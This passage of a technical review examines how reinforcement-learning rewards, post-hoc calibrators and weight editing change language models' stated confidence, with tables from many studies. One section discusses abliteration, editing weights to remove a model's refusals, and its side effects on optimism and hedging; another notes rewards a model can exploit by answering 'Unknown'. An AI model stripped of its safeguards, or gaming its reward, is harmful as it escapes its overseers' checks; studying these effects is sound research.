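| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

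RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. The classifier in the third row is a second language model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were correct. It came close to RLCR on HotpotQA but ranked answers less well on unfamiliar questions. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, RLCR and the classifier both had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier was better at identifying errors (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67).

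In RLCR, the model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence as a number. Leaving out the analysis raised the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the same analysis to the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the change in reward.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward on factual questions. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166 and the overconfidence gap from +52 points to +4.5, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The paper also reports that ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, but the starting value can't be right under the usual definitions, because ECE is never smaller than the overconfidence gap.

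### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that using a single reward for accuracy and calibration makes the two goals conflict. Their proof concerns an overconfident model whose correct responses tend to have higher confidence than its incorrect ones. Making the correct responses more likely raises average confidence, which is already too high. But the proof holds accuracy fixed when calculating the effect on calibration, even though accuracy rises in the same step, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. The proof also concerns individual training steps, so it doesn't contradict the result that reporting confidence honestly maximizes the expected reward in RLCR.

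Their alternative, *decoupled calibration policy optimization* (DCPO), gives separate rewards to separate parts of the response. The reasoning and answer get the usual 1 or 0. The confidence number loses reward in proportion to its distance from a target:

target = λ × (share of the group's answers that are correct) + (1 − λ) × c

The group is eight responses to the same question. If six of them are correct and λ is 0.5, the target is 0.875 for a correct response and 0.375 for a wrong one. Each reward changes only the probabilities of the tokens it applies to.

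The accompanying theorem assumes a proper score, but the confidence reward uses the absolute distance, which isn't one. In the example, if the model can't distinguish its correct responses from its wrong ones, its stated confidence should be 75%, but 87.5% minimizes the average distance from the targets. The method therefore still rewards some overconfidence unless the model learns to recognize its errors.

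In Ma and colleagues' mathematics tests, DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. The improvement in calibration is small, and another study did not find the same advantage in accuracy. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the same model with both methods. On their mathematics tests, accuracy was 65.3% with RLCR, 64.7% with DCPO and 64.2% with a right-or-wrong reward, so neither calibration method reduced accuracy. On general questions, RLCR and DCPO had almost the same ECE (0.312 and 0.324).

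### When a model always states the same confidence

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows sometimes. Wang and colleagues sampled responses from Qwen3 8B and two other open models and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 50%. The models mostly stated high confidence even when their answers were wrong.

They show how this slows training. Let π_i be the probability that the model states confidence level i, let u_i be the expected reward for that level, and let J be the average reward over all levels. The push on level i is

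π_i × (u_i − J)

Suppose a model answers a kind of question correctly 40% of the time, but states 95% confidence in 99 responses out of 100 and 40% in the other. Stating 40% earns a much better Brier reward on average, but the gradient towards it is only 0.003 because the model so rarely does it. If the model used the two numbers equally often, the gradient would be 0.076, about 25 times as large. With eight sampled responses per question, all eight would state 95% for about 92% of questions, so there would be no 40% response to compare them with.

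When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC didn't improve. The model's confidence had mostly moved between a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's score (1 if correct, 0 if incorrect). Since 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1, the researchers sample equal numbers of responses for every target value. The model is trained on the confidence numbers from all the sampled responses but on the reasoning from only the correct ones, so that it doesn't learn to reproduce faulty reasoning.

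Starting from CalibSFT lowered RLCR's ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions. It also raised AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods tested, and raised average accuracy by more than a point. CalibSFT alone was less successful. On general questions, it lowered the original model's ECE from 0.469 to 0.255 but also lowered its AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

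### Five scoring rules on the same forecasting questions

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel and colleagues use such rewards to train GPT-OSS-120B to forecast events. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells tools for producing forecasting data, and the other two are academics. The model was trained on 7,076 yes-or-no questions and tested on 965 others, each with a fixed set of news summaries. The researchers kept the model, data, number of training steps and other settings the same for every reward.

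All five rewards are proper scores, but they differ in how much they penalize errors in different parts of the scale. For the two beta scores, the effect of a small change in the forecast p is proportional to a weight:

w(p) = p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

With a = b = 1 the weight is the same everywhere, which gives the Brier score. Beta(2,8) puts the most weight near 0.125, and Beta(8,8) puts it near 0.5. The spherical score is the probability given to the actual outcome divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²).

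| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Tokens per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| *Always forecasting 28.5%* | *0.204* | *0* | *0.500* | |

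Every reward improved the Brier score. Beta(8,8) did the least for calibration, perhaps because it puts so little weight on low probabilities. Its weight at 0.1 is nearly 1,300 times smaller than at 0.5, so a forecast of 0.05 earns almost the same reward as one of 0.15. Only 28.5% of the test questions resolved as Yes, so many of the right forecasts were probably in that low range.

The original model's Brier score was 0.018 better than that of a constant forecast at the base rate (the last row). The best two trained versions scored 0.039 better than the constant forecast, so training roughly doubled the model's advantage.

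### How much of the gain was a shift towards "no"?

In the training set, 27.0% of questions resolved as Yes, almost the same share as in the test set. A model could therefore improve just by learning that most of these events don't happen. The trained versions did give low probabilities much more often than the original.

Turtel and colleagues used the bias-information-noise method to estimate where the gains came from. Each number below is a percentage of the method's estimate of the original model's Brier score.

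| Reward | From less bias | From less noise | From more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

Correcting bias accounts for about 60% of the estimated gain with the log and Brier rewards, and for more with the spherical and Beta(2,8) rewards. A cruder calculation gives a similar answer. As in the cancer-trial test, shifting every forecast equally gains at most the square of the average error. That error can't exceed the original model's ECE of 0.110, so the shift could account for at most 0.012 of the total improvement of 0.021, or about 57%.

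Better discrimination accounts for a smaller part. AUROC rose from 0.725 to at most 0.751, and drawing more samples from the original model would have achieved some of this increase. Taking the median of five forecasts raised the original's AUROC to 0.742, about the same as a single forecast from the log-trained version, but didn't improve its calibration (ECE stayed at 0.107). Taking medians also raised the log-trained version's AUROC to 0.752 and the Brier-trained version's to 0.771. Training therefore taught the model a little about which events were more likely.

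The Brier-trained version's lead in AUROC disappeared in the repeated runs, where the log and Brier rewards both averaged 0.740. The log-trained runs had a lower average ECE (0.043 against 0.066), though their ECE varied widely from run to run. In the decomposition, the Brier-trained forecasts still had more information, while the log-trained ones had less bias and noise. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the Brier reward would suit people who average several forecasts, and the log reward would suit those who act on a single forecast.

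The experiment lacks a comparison with Platt scaling of the original model's forecasts, which would have shown how much of the gain required changing the weights. The study also used only one model, and the most verbose version generated about seven times as much text as the least verbose, so the versions didn't use equal amounts of computation.

### How the algorithm can spoil a proper score

A model trained with a proper score can still learn the wrong probabilities if the training algorithm rescales the score. Most of these experiments use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which takes a group of responses to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The standard version then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

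*AlphaBet* shows why that division distorts forecasts, extending a result by Bereket and Leskovec for yes-or-no questions. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the model's forecasts cluster closely around 0.10. A small change in the forecast affects the Brier score nine times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't. The event is also nine times less likely to happen than not, and at an honest forecast the two effects balance. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the effects equal in size, so the common outcome dominates. According to *AlphaBet*'s formula, training then pushes the model towards

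(0.1 / 1.8) / (0.1 / 1.8 + 0.9 / 0.2) ≈ 0.012

The forecast would therefore move from 10% towards about 1%. With several options, the distortion can also make forecasts too cautious. Subtracting the average is harmless. In *AlphaBet*'s experiments, dividing by the standard deviation worsened the probability scores but left accuracy largely unchanged, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Turtel and colleagues left out the division.

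### Other forecasting runs

In *Future-as-Label*, also from Lightning Rod Labs, Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with the log score on 5,120 questions generated from news. On 500 similar questions, the Brier score fell from 0.243 to 0.198 and ECE from 0.173 to 0.060. On 293 Metaculus questions, the Brier score also improved, and ECE fell from 0.218 to 0.104. The original model was weak, barely better than answering 50% every time.

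Chandak and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter OpenForecaster mainly on the short-answer questions in OpenForesight. When they rewarded only accuracy, the model's probability score was worse than if it had given every answer 0% confidence. When they used the RLCR reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its samples. This happened because an honest guess with a 5% chance of being right earns only 0.05² = 0.0025 on average, hardly more than the 0 for "Unknown". Chandak and colleagues then added another point for each correct answer, which raises the average reward for that guess to 0.0525. The share of "Unknown" samples fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved without worsening the probability score.

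*Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (Thinking Machines, March 2026) describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B with the Brier score on about 10,000 questions. Mantic used Thinking Machines' commercial training service, so both companies had an interest in a good result. The model's score on a Metaculus tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Always answering 18.8%, the previous tournament's share of Yes outcomes, would have scored 22.3. The scale is a rescaled log score, so the gain amounts to a fall in log loss from 0.426 to 0.376, similar to the fall from 0.559 to 0.513 for the log-trained version in the five-rule experiment. Mantic doesn't report calibration error, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better calibration and how much from better discrimination. Without Mantic's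 research summaries and forecasting tools, training added 3 points instead of 7.

*AlphaBet* trained GLM-4.5-Air to search for its own evidence and forecast the same event on several dates. On 230 events from Forecast-Dojo, a forecasting test with a dated news archive, the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. These questions often have several options and the score adds up the errors on all of them, so these scores aren't comparable with the ones above. Dividing the probability evenly between the options would have scored 0.771. Accuracy also rose, from 41.6% to 50.5%. Swapping the evidence gathered by the trained and untrained models showed that training had improved both the research and the forecasts based on it.

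Researchers also have to decide how to score a response with no readable forecast. *FutureWorld* (2026), which trains on live questions and waits for the outcomes, gives such a response the worst possible Brier score. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) also describes a softer rule, which scores a missing forecast as if it were 50%. Under the softer rule, a model that gives no forecast scores better than one that makes an honest forecast that turns out badly wrong.

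### Retraining the model or correcting its output

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison of retraining a model with correcting its forecasts. Its Beta-Bernoulli calibrator is a separate language model with only 1 billion parameters. The calibrator takes a question and another model's forecast, and produces a distribution over possible probabilities, whose mean is the corrected forecast. It was trained on the outcomes of 7,824 Metaculus and Polymarket questions, and on the spread of people's forecasts or market prices for those questions.

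Dai and colleagues tested the calibrator on 1,614 later questions from the same platforms and on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a platform absent from its training data. The tests included both *Future-as-Label*'s model and OpenForecaster.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Brier score, Kalshi | ECE, Kalshi | AUROC, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.661 | 0.238 | 0.097 | 0.651 |
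| With isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.662 | 0.244 | 0.141 | 0.651 |
| Retrained (*Future-as-Label*) | 0.137 | 0.046 | 0.677 | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.638 |
| With the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.686 | 0.228 | 0.059 | 0.658 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.633 | 0.258 | 0.116 | 0.609 |
| With isotonic regression | 0.141 | 0.054 | 0.638 | 0.258 | 0.152 | 0.608 |
| Retrained (OpenForecaster) | 0.157 | 0.084 | 0.663 | 0.244 | 0.093 | 0.632 |
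| With the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.137 | 0.050 | 0.673 | 0.235 | 0.061 | 0.620 |

On Metaculus and Polymarket questions, isotonic regression, which takes seconds to fit, calibrated the larger model as well as retraining did and the smaller model better. Corrections such as isotonic regression had an advantage in this comparison, because Dai and colleagues fitted them to earlier questions from the same two platforms, while the retrained models had learned mostly from news questions. Retraining also improved discrimination, which isotonic regression can hardly do.

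On Kalshi, however, *Future-as-Label*'s model did worse than the original Qwen3 32B on all three measures, and isotonic regression also worsened calibration. A difference in base rates may explain both results. Several weak forecasters were about 83% accurate on the first test but only about 60% on Kalshi, which suggests that "no" was the right answer much less often on Kalshi. If so, learning to lean towards "no" would help on the first test but hurt on Kalshi.

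The calibrator improved on the original models everywhere, perhaps because it reads the question and can apply different corrections to different subjects. It also does some forecasting itself. Without an initial forecast, it had a Brier score of 0.140 and an AUROC of 0.650 on the first test, close to the scores of Qwen3 32B with isotonic regression. The improvement therefore isn't evidence that the original models only needed recalibration.

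People who can train a model can use both retraining and correction. Applying the calibrator to the retrained forecasters improved their Brier scores from 0.137 to 0.132 and from 0.157 to 0.136. People who only have access to a commercial model's answers can only use correction, which improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125. For a fairer comparison of the two approaches, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends giving both the same model, data and computing budget.

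### Does calibration carry over to other tasks?

Calibration gained on one task often carries over partly to others. A model trained with RLCR on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.21 on six other question sets, about half that of the untrained model but seven times its own ECE on HotpotQA. An overconfident model can lower its ECE just by becoming less confident in every answer, so the rise in AUROC from 0.54 to 0.68 is better evidence that the model had learned to recognize its errors. Training on mathematics carried over less well, with an AUROC of 0.60 on other subjects. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining error is often high and that the model can still be confident in several contradictory answers.

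Chandak and colleagues found that training on forecasts also improved calibration on three tests of knowledge and reasoning (SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro). This suggests that forecasting can teach a model something general about expressing doubt. But the model in *Future-as-Label* became better calibrated on Metaculus questions and worse calibrated on Kalshi questions, although both sets consist of yes-or-no forecasts. Changing the base rate may affect calibration more than changing the type of task.

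### Did anyone measure the wording?

None of the forecasting studies reports how often the explanations hedge or how decisive they sound. In the five-rule experiment, the reward depends only on the final number and the outcome, so a model could write "almost certainly not" beside a forecast of 0.30 without reducing its reward. Training did change the length of the text, with averages ranging from 363 to 2,692 tokens, but nobody has checked whether the wording became more cautious as the numerical forecasts improved.

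Two of the question-answering studies come closer. Wang and colleagues trained a version of RLCR that states "low", "medium" or "high" confidence instead of a number. Starting the training from CalibSFT raised this version's AUROC from 0.74 to 0.80 on mathematics and from 0.64 to 0.68 on general questions. But these are fixed labels that follow the answer, and they don't show how confident the answer itself sounds.

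Guo and colleagues trained a model to insert a marker for uncertainty while it reasons. A correct answer scores 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer scores −2 without it and 0 with it. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it, so it should use the marker when p is below about 57%. After training, the marker appeared in 59% of responses with wrong answers, up from 38%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but some of that gain may come from better formatting, because the share of responses with a proper answer line also rose, from 59% to almost 100%.

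## What does editing weights directly do to confidence and hedging?

People usually edit a model's weights directly to change something other than its confidence, such as a fact or its tendency to refuse requests, so any change in confidence is a side effect. Rewards based on scoring rules, by contrast, change confidence on purpose. After factual edits, models have given the new answer too little probability where it is right and too much where it is wrong. In a study of two models edited to stop refusing, both became more optimistic about share prices and used words of doubt less often. Stated confidence rose clearly in one and barely moved in the other.

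### New facts with too little confidence

Hasegawa and colleagues replaced true facts with false ones, such as Leonardo DiCaprio being a citizen of Syria, and counted the new answer as correct. They tested five base models and their tuned versions with three editing methods. ROME calculates a change to one layer that seems to store the fact. MEND trains a small helper network that turns an ordinary training step into an edit. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights.

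Each fact was tested with the wording used for the edit and with a reworded prompt. After a ROME edit, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer 98.6% of the time with the original wording and was underconfident by 4.5 points. With reworded prompts, it gave the new answer 69.0% of the time and was underconfident by 14.3 points. The table averages the reworded-prompt results over the five models of each kind.

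| Edit | Accuracy, base | Overconfidence gap, base | Accuracy, tuned | Overconfidence gap, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (true fact) | 15% | −3 points | 16% | +6 points |
| ROME | 59% | −11 points | 55% | −5 points |
| MEND | 28% | +3 points | 22% | +12 points |
| IKE (prompt only) | 84% | −12 points | 79% | −8 points |

ROME lowered the gap in all ten models and IKE in nine. MEND raised it in eight, but most of its edits failed. On a second set of facts, where its edits worked much better, MEND lowered the gap in all ten models. Underconfidence therefore seems to accompany successful edits, whatever the method. Changing the weights can't be the whole cause, because IKE doesn't change them.

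Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that an editing method has succeeded once the new answer is clearly more probable than the others. Suppose the new answer, "Syria", has a 60% probability on every reworded prompt. A model that picks the most probable answer will output "Syria" every time, so its accuracy is 100% but its confidence is only 60%. If software passes questions to human operators when the answer probability is low, the operators would receive many questions that the model had answered correctly. If software samples tokens instead of picking the most probable answer, the model would give another answer 40% of the time.

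The comparison with the unedited models is less reliable than the finding of underconfidence. Both Qwen models scored zero on the true facts, on 837 questions in one set and 1,301 in the other. They must be able to answer some of these correctly, so the scoring probably marked correct answers wrong because of their form. The paper also reports identical IKE results for both versions of Llama 3.2 3B on reworded prompts, which looks like a copying error.

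The tuned models were more overconfident before editing, so ROME and IKE, which pushed towards underconfidence, partly cancelled that error and often left them closer to neutral than the base models. Hasegawa and colleagues attribute the difference to preference training, although the tuned Mistral model may have had only instruction tuning. An editor couldn't rely on this cancellation in a different model, because the two errors would have to be about the same size.

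### The same facts with too much confidence elsewhere

*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) found what looks like the opposite problem. In its main example, an edit changes the founder of Microsoft to Steve Jobs. The paper measured how much probability the edited model gives the new answer on related questions, where that answer is wrong. The table shows averages for GPT-J, an older open model, after ROME edits.

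| Kind of question | Probability of the new answer, before → after | Questions where the correct answer is more probable than the new one, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step: "Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend?" | 0.3% → 41.0% | 94% → 35% |
| Same subject: "When was Microsoft founded?" | 0.6% → 54.2% | 80% → 7% |
| Same relation: "Who is the founder of Amazon?" | 0.3% → 2.5% | 84% → 80% |

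The formula for a ROME edit helps to explain this pattern. ROME treats a layer's table of weights W as a lookup table. The subject, here "Microsoft", produces a list of numbers k called a key, and the layer returns Wk. The edit changes W so that k returns a chosen result v instead. For any other key x, the layer's output then changes by

s(x) × (v − Wk), where s(x) = (k · C⁻¹x) / (k · C⁻¹k)

C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. At x = k, s is 1 and the layer returns exactly v. If the other question also mentions Microsoft, its key is probably similar, so s is large and the output moves most of the way towards "Steve Jobs". A question about Amazon has a different key, so the output hardly changes. Fine-tuning and MEND don't concentrate on the subject's key, and they also raised the probability of the new answer on questions about other companies, to 56% for fine-tuning and 13% for MEND.

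Both findings can hold for the same edit. Suppose it gives "Steve Jobs" a 55% probability on any question that mentions Microsoft. On reworded questions about the founder, the model answers correctly every time with 55% confidence, a gap of −45 points. On questions about the founding date, it answers "Steve Jobs" every time with the same confidence, a gap of +55 points. Averaged over equal numbers of both, the gap would be only +5 points, so a researcher could conclude that the edit had hardly affected calibration. Nobody seems to have measured both errors on the same set of edits, but the two studies share a method and at least one model, Llama 2 7B.

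One obvious remedy, training the edit on several wordings of the new fact, made the overfitting worse, perhaps because the model learned to say "Steve Jobs" however the sentence was phrased. Adding other facts about the subject, such as the location of Microsoft's headquarters, helped. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a method called *Learn the Inference*, which trains the edit to reproduce the internal state and output the unedited model would have with the new fact in its prompt. On questions about the same subject, this cut the new answer's probability from 54.2% to 10.2%, still far above the original 0.6%. The method might not fix the underconfidence on reworded questions, since Hasegawa and colleagues found that models with the new fact in their prompts were underconfident too.

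*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that edits exploit shortcuts instead of changing how the model interprets a sentence. It tests edited models on negated prompts, where the new answer is wrong. On one test set, after editing with MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once, the new answer appeared for 98.0% of ordinary prompts and 95.7% of negated ones. Adding Learn the Inference raised the first figure to 99.5% and left the second at 95.7%. A high probability after an edit may therefore show only that the model has linked a name to an answer.

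### Editing towards a spread of answers

Editing can also correct probabilities. In *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026), the target of an edit is a set of answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer. If half of the people asked a question give one answer, 30% another and 20% a third, the edited model should give those answers in the same proportions.

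The method, SoftEdit, learns a small change to the model's last layer for each edited question and stores it separately. When a new question is close enough in meaning to an edited one, the software temporarily applies the stored change. The model is trained to match the target probabilities on the edited question, keep roughly the same probabilities when the question is reworded, and respond differently when a detail is changed in a way that changes the answer.

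Qiu and colleagues score the match between the model's probabilities and people's answers as

alignment = 1 − √JSD

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. With the 50%, 30% and 20% above, a model that always gave the first answer would score only 0.44, although its answer would count as correct. They tested three language models on everyday questions with several acceptable answers. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

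| Method | Alignment, edited questions | Alignment, reworded questions | Alignment, similar questions with different answers | Unrelated answers left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on the most popular answer | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning on all the answers | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 23% |
| SoftEdit | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 76% |

The low starting scores exaggerate the original miscalibration, because Qiu and colleagues edited the model only on questions it had answered wrongly. Much of the improvement comes from supplying acceptable answers. SoftEdit also changed about a quarter of the model's answers to unrelated questions, all of which were originally correct, so it is less local than its design suggests.

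Temperature scaling failed on this task because it applies one correction to every question and leaves the order of the answers unchanged. However, SoftEdit requires data on how people answered each question, which temperature scaling does not. "Calibration" here means matching the distribution of people's answers, so if 70% of people hold a false belief, a perfect SoftEdit edit would make the model state it 70% of the time. The method suits surveys or questions with several reasonable answers, but it is less suited to forecasting, because forecasters rarely know the right probability for even one event.

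### 21,600 calls on Warsaw stocks

The other kind of edit changes a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) tested whether this also affects decisions unrelated to refusal. The study compared the official versions of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B with edited versions from a single publisher.

Each of the four versions played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether a stock would go up or down. They all received the same prompt, briefs from four analysts, and transcripts of debates between optimists and pessimists. Each version made five predictions for each of 60 stocks on each of 18 Saturdays between March and July 2026, for a total of 5,400 predictions per version and 21,600 overall. None of the versions refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

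Each response also contained a stated confidence and a time horizon of one, two or four weeks. The model had to add a "confession", one true sentence that counted against its own decision, which Fafuła included to bring out doubt. The task was designed to be nearly unpredictable, so a consistent difference between two versions of the model suggests an inclination rather than better forecasting.

| Measure | Gemma, change after the edit (95% interval) | Qwen, change after the edit (95% interval) |
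|---|---|---|
| Up-calls | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Mean stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Length of the confession | +4.0 words (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 words (7.1 to 7.7) |
| Uncertainty words per 100 | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |
| Concessive words per 100 | +1.39 (1.31 to 1.48) | +1.00 (0.88 to 1.12) |
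| One-week horizons | −0.24 points (−0.54 to −0.02) | −42.0 points (−46.5 to −37.5) |

The intervals come from resampling whole weeks. The rise in up-calls is the strongest result. Fafuła had predicted it in a preregistration, a public plan fixed before the main data collection. It appeared among both large and medium-sized companies. The rise didn't reflect skill. For the large companies, the edited Gemma's calls gained an average of 0.57% in weeks when the market rose and lost 0.61% when it fell, while the original's results were close to zero in both.

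Fafuła emphasizes that the same edit moved confidence in opposite directions, and the intervals don't overlap. But Gemma's average fell by less than one point on a 100-point scale, so it is safer to conclude that the edit made Qwen much more confident and hardly affected Gemma's average. The share of Gemma's predictions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%, but because the average changed so little, many of the predictions that crossed this cutoff probably moved only slightly. Fafuła also chose the cutoff after seeing the data.

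### Fewer words of doubt

Uncertainty words in the confessions fell from 3.68 to 2.73 per 100 for Gemma and from 3.46 to 1.29 for Qwen. Concessive words such as "although" and "despite" became more common in both. When both kinds of words are counted together, the rate rose by 0.43 for Gemma and fell by 1.17 for Qwen.

Longer confessions could explain part of the fall, because added words lower the share of uncertainty words even if their number stays the same. For Gemma, four extra words would account for the whole drop if the original confessions averaged about 11 or 12 words. For Qwen, the original confessions would have had to average about four words, which is implausible for a sentence that argues against a decision. Qwen's edited version therefore almost certainly used fewer uncertainty words per confession, while some of Gemma's drop may be due to length. Adding an "although" clause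 would both lengthen the sentence and increase the concessive count.

The edits didn't make the models' choices less stable. Across the four versions, 91% to 95% of the sets of five predictions were unanimous. Fafuła concludes that expressed doubt "lives in the report, not in the behavior", since the edited Gemma stated slightly less confidence but its predictions were no less consistent. A confidence drop of 0.008 would hardly affect the choices anyway. The Qwen result is better evidence, because its confidence rose by about 11 points without a matching change in stability. But Qwen's predictions were already so consistent that they had little room to become more so.

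### What the confidence shift implies for calibration

Fafuła doesn't calculate calibration, but we can infer the edit's effect on it from the results. If every version is right about half the time, as Fafuła's finding of no skill suggests, the edit changes the overconfidence gap by as much as it changes mean confidence. Qwen's gap would then grow by 10.9 points and Gemma's would shrink by 0.8.

Almost all of Qwen's predictions, before and after the edit, had a stated confidence above 0.60. At 50% accuracy, the original model would therefore already be overconfident by more than 10 points, and the edit would have made this much worse, raising it to more than 20 points.

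The assumption of equal accuracy needs checking, because an optimist is right more often in a rising market. Suppose a share s of the stocks rises and the calls contain no useful information. A model that predicts a rise with frequency u then has an accuracy of

us + (1 − u)(1 − s)

Raising the share of up-calls, u, by d changes accuracy by d(2s − 1), where s is the share of stocks that rose. If 55% of the stocks rose, the extra up-calls would add 1.2 points to Gemma's accuracy and 0.7 to Qwen's. Qwen's gap would still grow by about 10 points. Gemma's would shrink by 2.0 points, but if only 45% of the stocks rose, it would grow by 0.4. The result for Qwen is therefore fairly safe, but whether Gemma's gap grows or shrinks depends on how many stocks rose.

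The difference in time horizons is a more serious complication. The original Qwen chose a one-week horizon about 95% of the time, and the edited version about 55%. Some of the edited version's extra confidence may come from predictions about the next two or four weeks, which could be easier to get right if prices keep drifting upwards. Fafuła scored every call on the following week's return, regardless of the horizon chosen. Comparing confidence only where both versions chose one week would help show how much of the increase comes from the longer horizons. Anyone could do this with the individual decisions Fafuła has published.

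### False findings from file formats and templates

When Fafuła compared the uncompressed 16-bit versions of Gemma, the edited model used fewer uncertainty words, but its stated confidence was slightly lower. An earlier pilot had suggested that the edit removed doubt, because the edited model used fewer uncertainty words and almost never stated low confidence. But the pilot compared two models that different programs had compressed to 4-bit numbers, and one of them also had other technical modifications.

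The pilot's predictions were also much less stable. Each question was sampled five times, and 45% of these five-answer sets contained both up and down predictions, compared with 5% to 9% in the main study. Fafuła blames the 4-bit format and a more complex prompt. Since both changed between the studies, we can't tell how much each contributed.

A second error in the main study came from the edited Gemma's outdated chat template, which added brackets to the instructions and printed line breaks as ordinary characters. The original Gemma received clean instructions, so the two versions had different prompts. Fafuła noticed the error by comparing each request's token count, then discarded all the edited Gemma's predictions and collected them again with the correct template. For Qwen, the token counts matched in all 1,080 combinations of stock and week.

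Neither error would have been obvious from the answers, which were readable and in the right format. Other studies of publicly shared edited models face the same risk, because whoever uploaded the model may have changed more than the weights.

### Fafuła's replies to objections

Fafuła argues that the rising market can't by itself explain why one version of each model was more optimistic than the other, because both versions read the same evidence. The index of large companies gained 15.4% over the period, but the difference also appeared in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. It was positive in 16 of the 18 weeks for each model. The argument is convincing about the direction of the effect, though the size might differ in a long decline.

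Fafuła answers the complaint that 18 weeks is too short by saying that this limits conclusions about profits, but not about inclinations. Fafuła also answers the complaint that weekly share prices are nearly random by saying that they were chosen for that reason. Both replies are fair, but neither shows that the models would be more optimistic in another role or about other subjects.

The edit might also have damaged the models. Fafuła points out that every response was in a valid format and that Qwen followed the detailed instructions equally well before and after the edit. Gemma did slightly worse, naming a specific price or level that would reverse its decision in 85% of cases instead of 95%. These checks mostly test whether a model can give answers in the required form, so they don't rule out damage to its judgment. The fact that both models changed in the same direction is better evidence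 against random damage.

Fafuła also rejects the idea that the edited models simply speak more freely, because the originals never refused the task and freer speech should have raised confidence in both models. The second argument is weak because Gemma's confidence barely changed. The first is inconclusive because training a model to refuse might also make it cautious about predictions, so removing its tendency to refuse could weaken that caution.

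The study lacks a control edit, a change of similar size to the same weights that leaves refusals intact. Without one, we don't know whether removing refusals caused the optimism or whether many other edits would have done the same. The publisher also hasn't fully disclosed how it made the edited versions, so they may contain other changes. Fafuła acknowledges this and several other limits, including that the study covers only one publisher, one task and one language, Polish. The optimism might also be a general positivity that isn't specific to finance.

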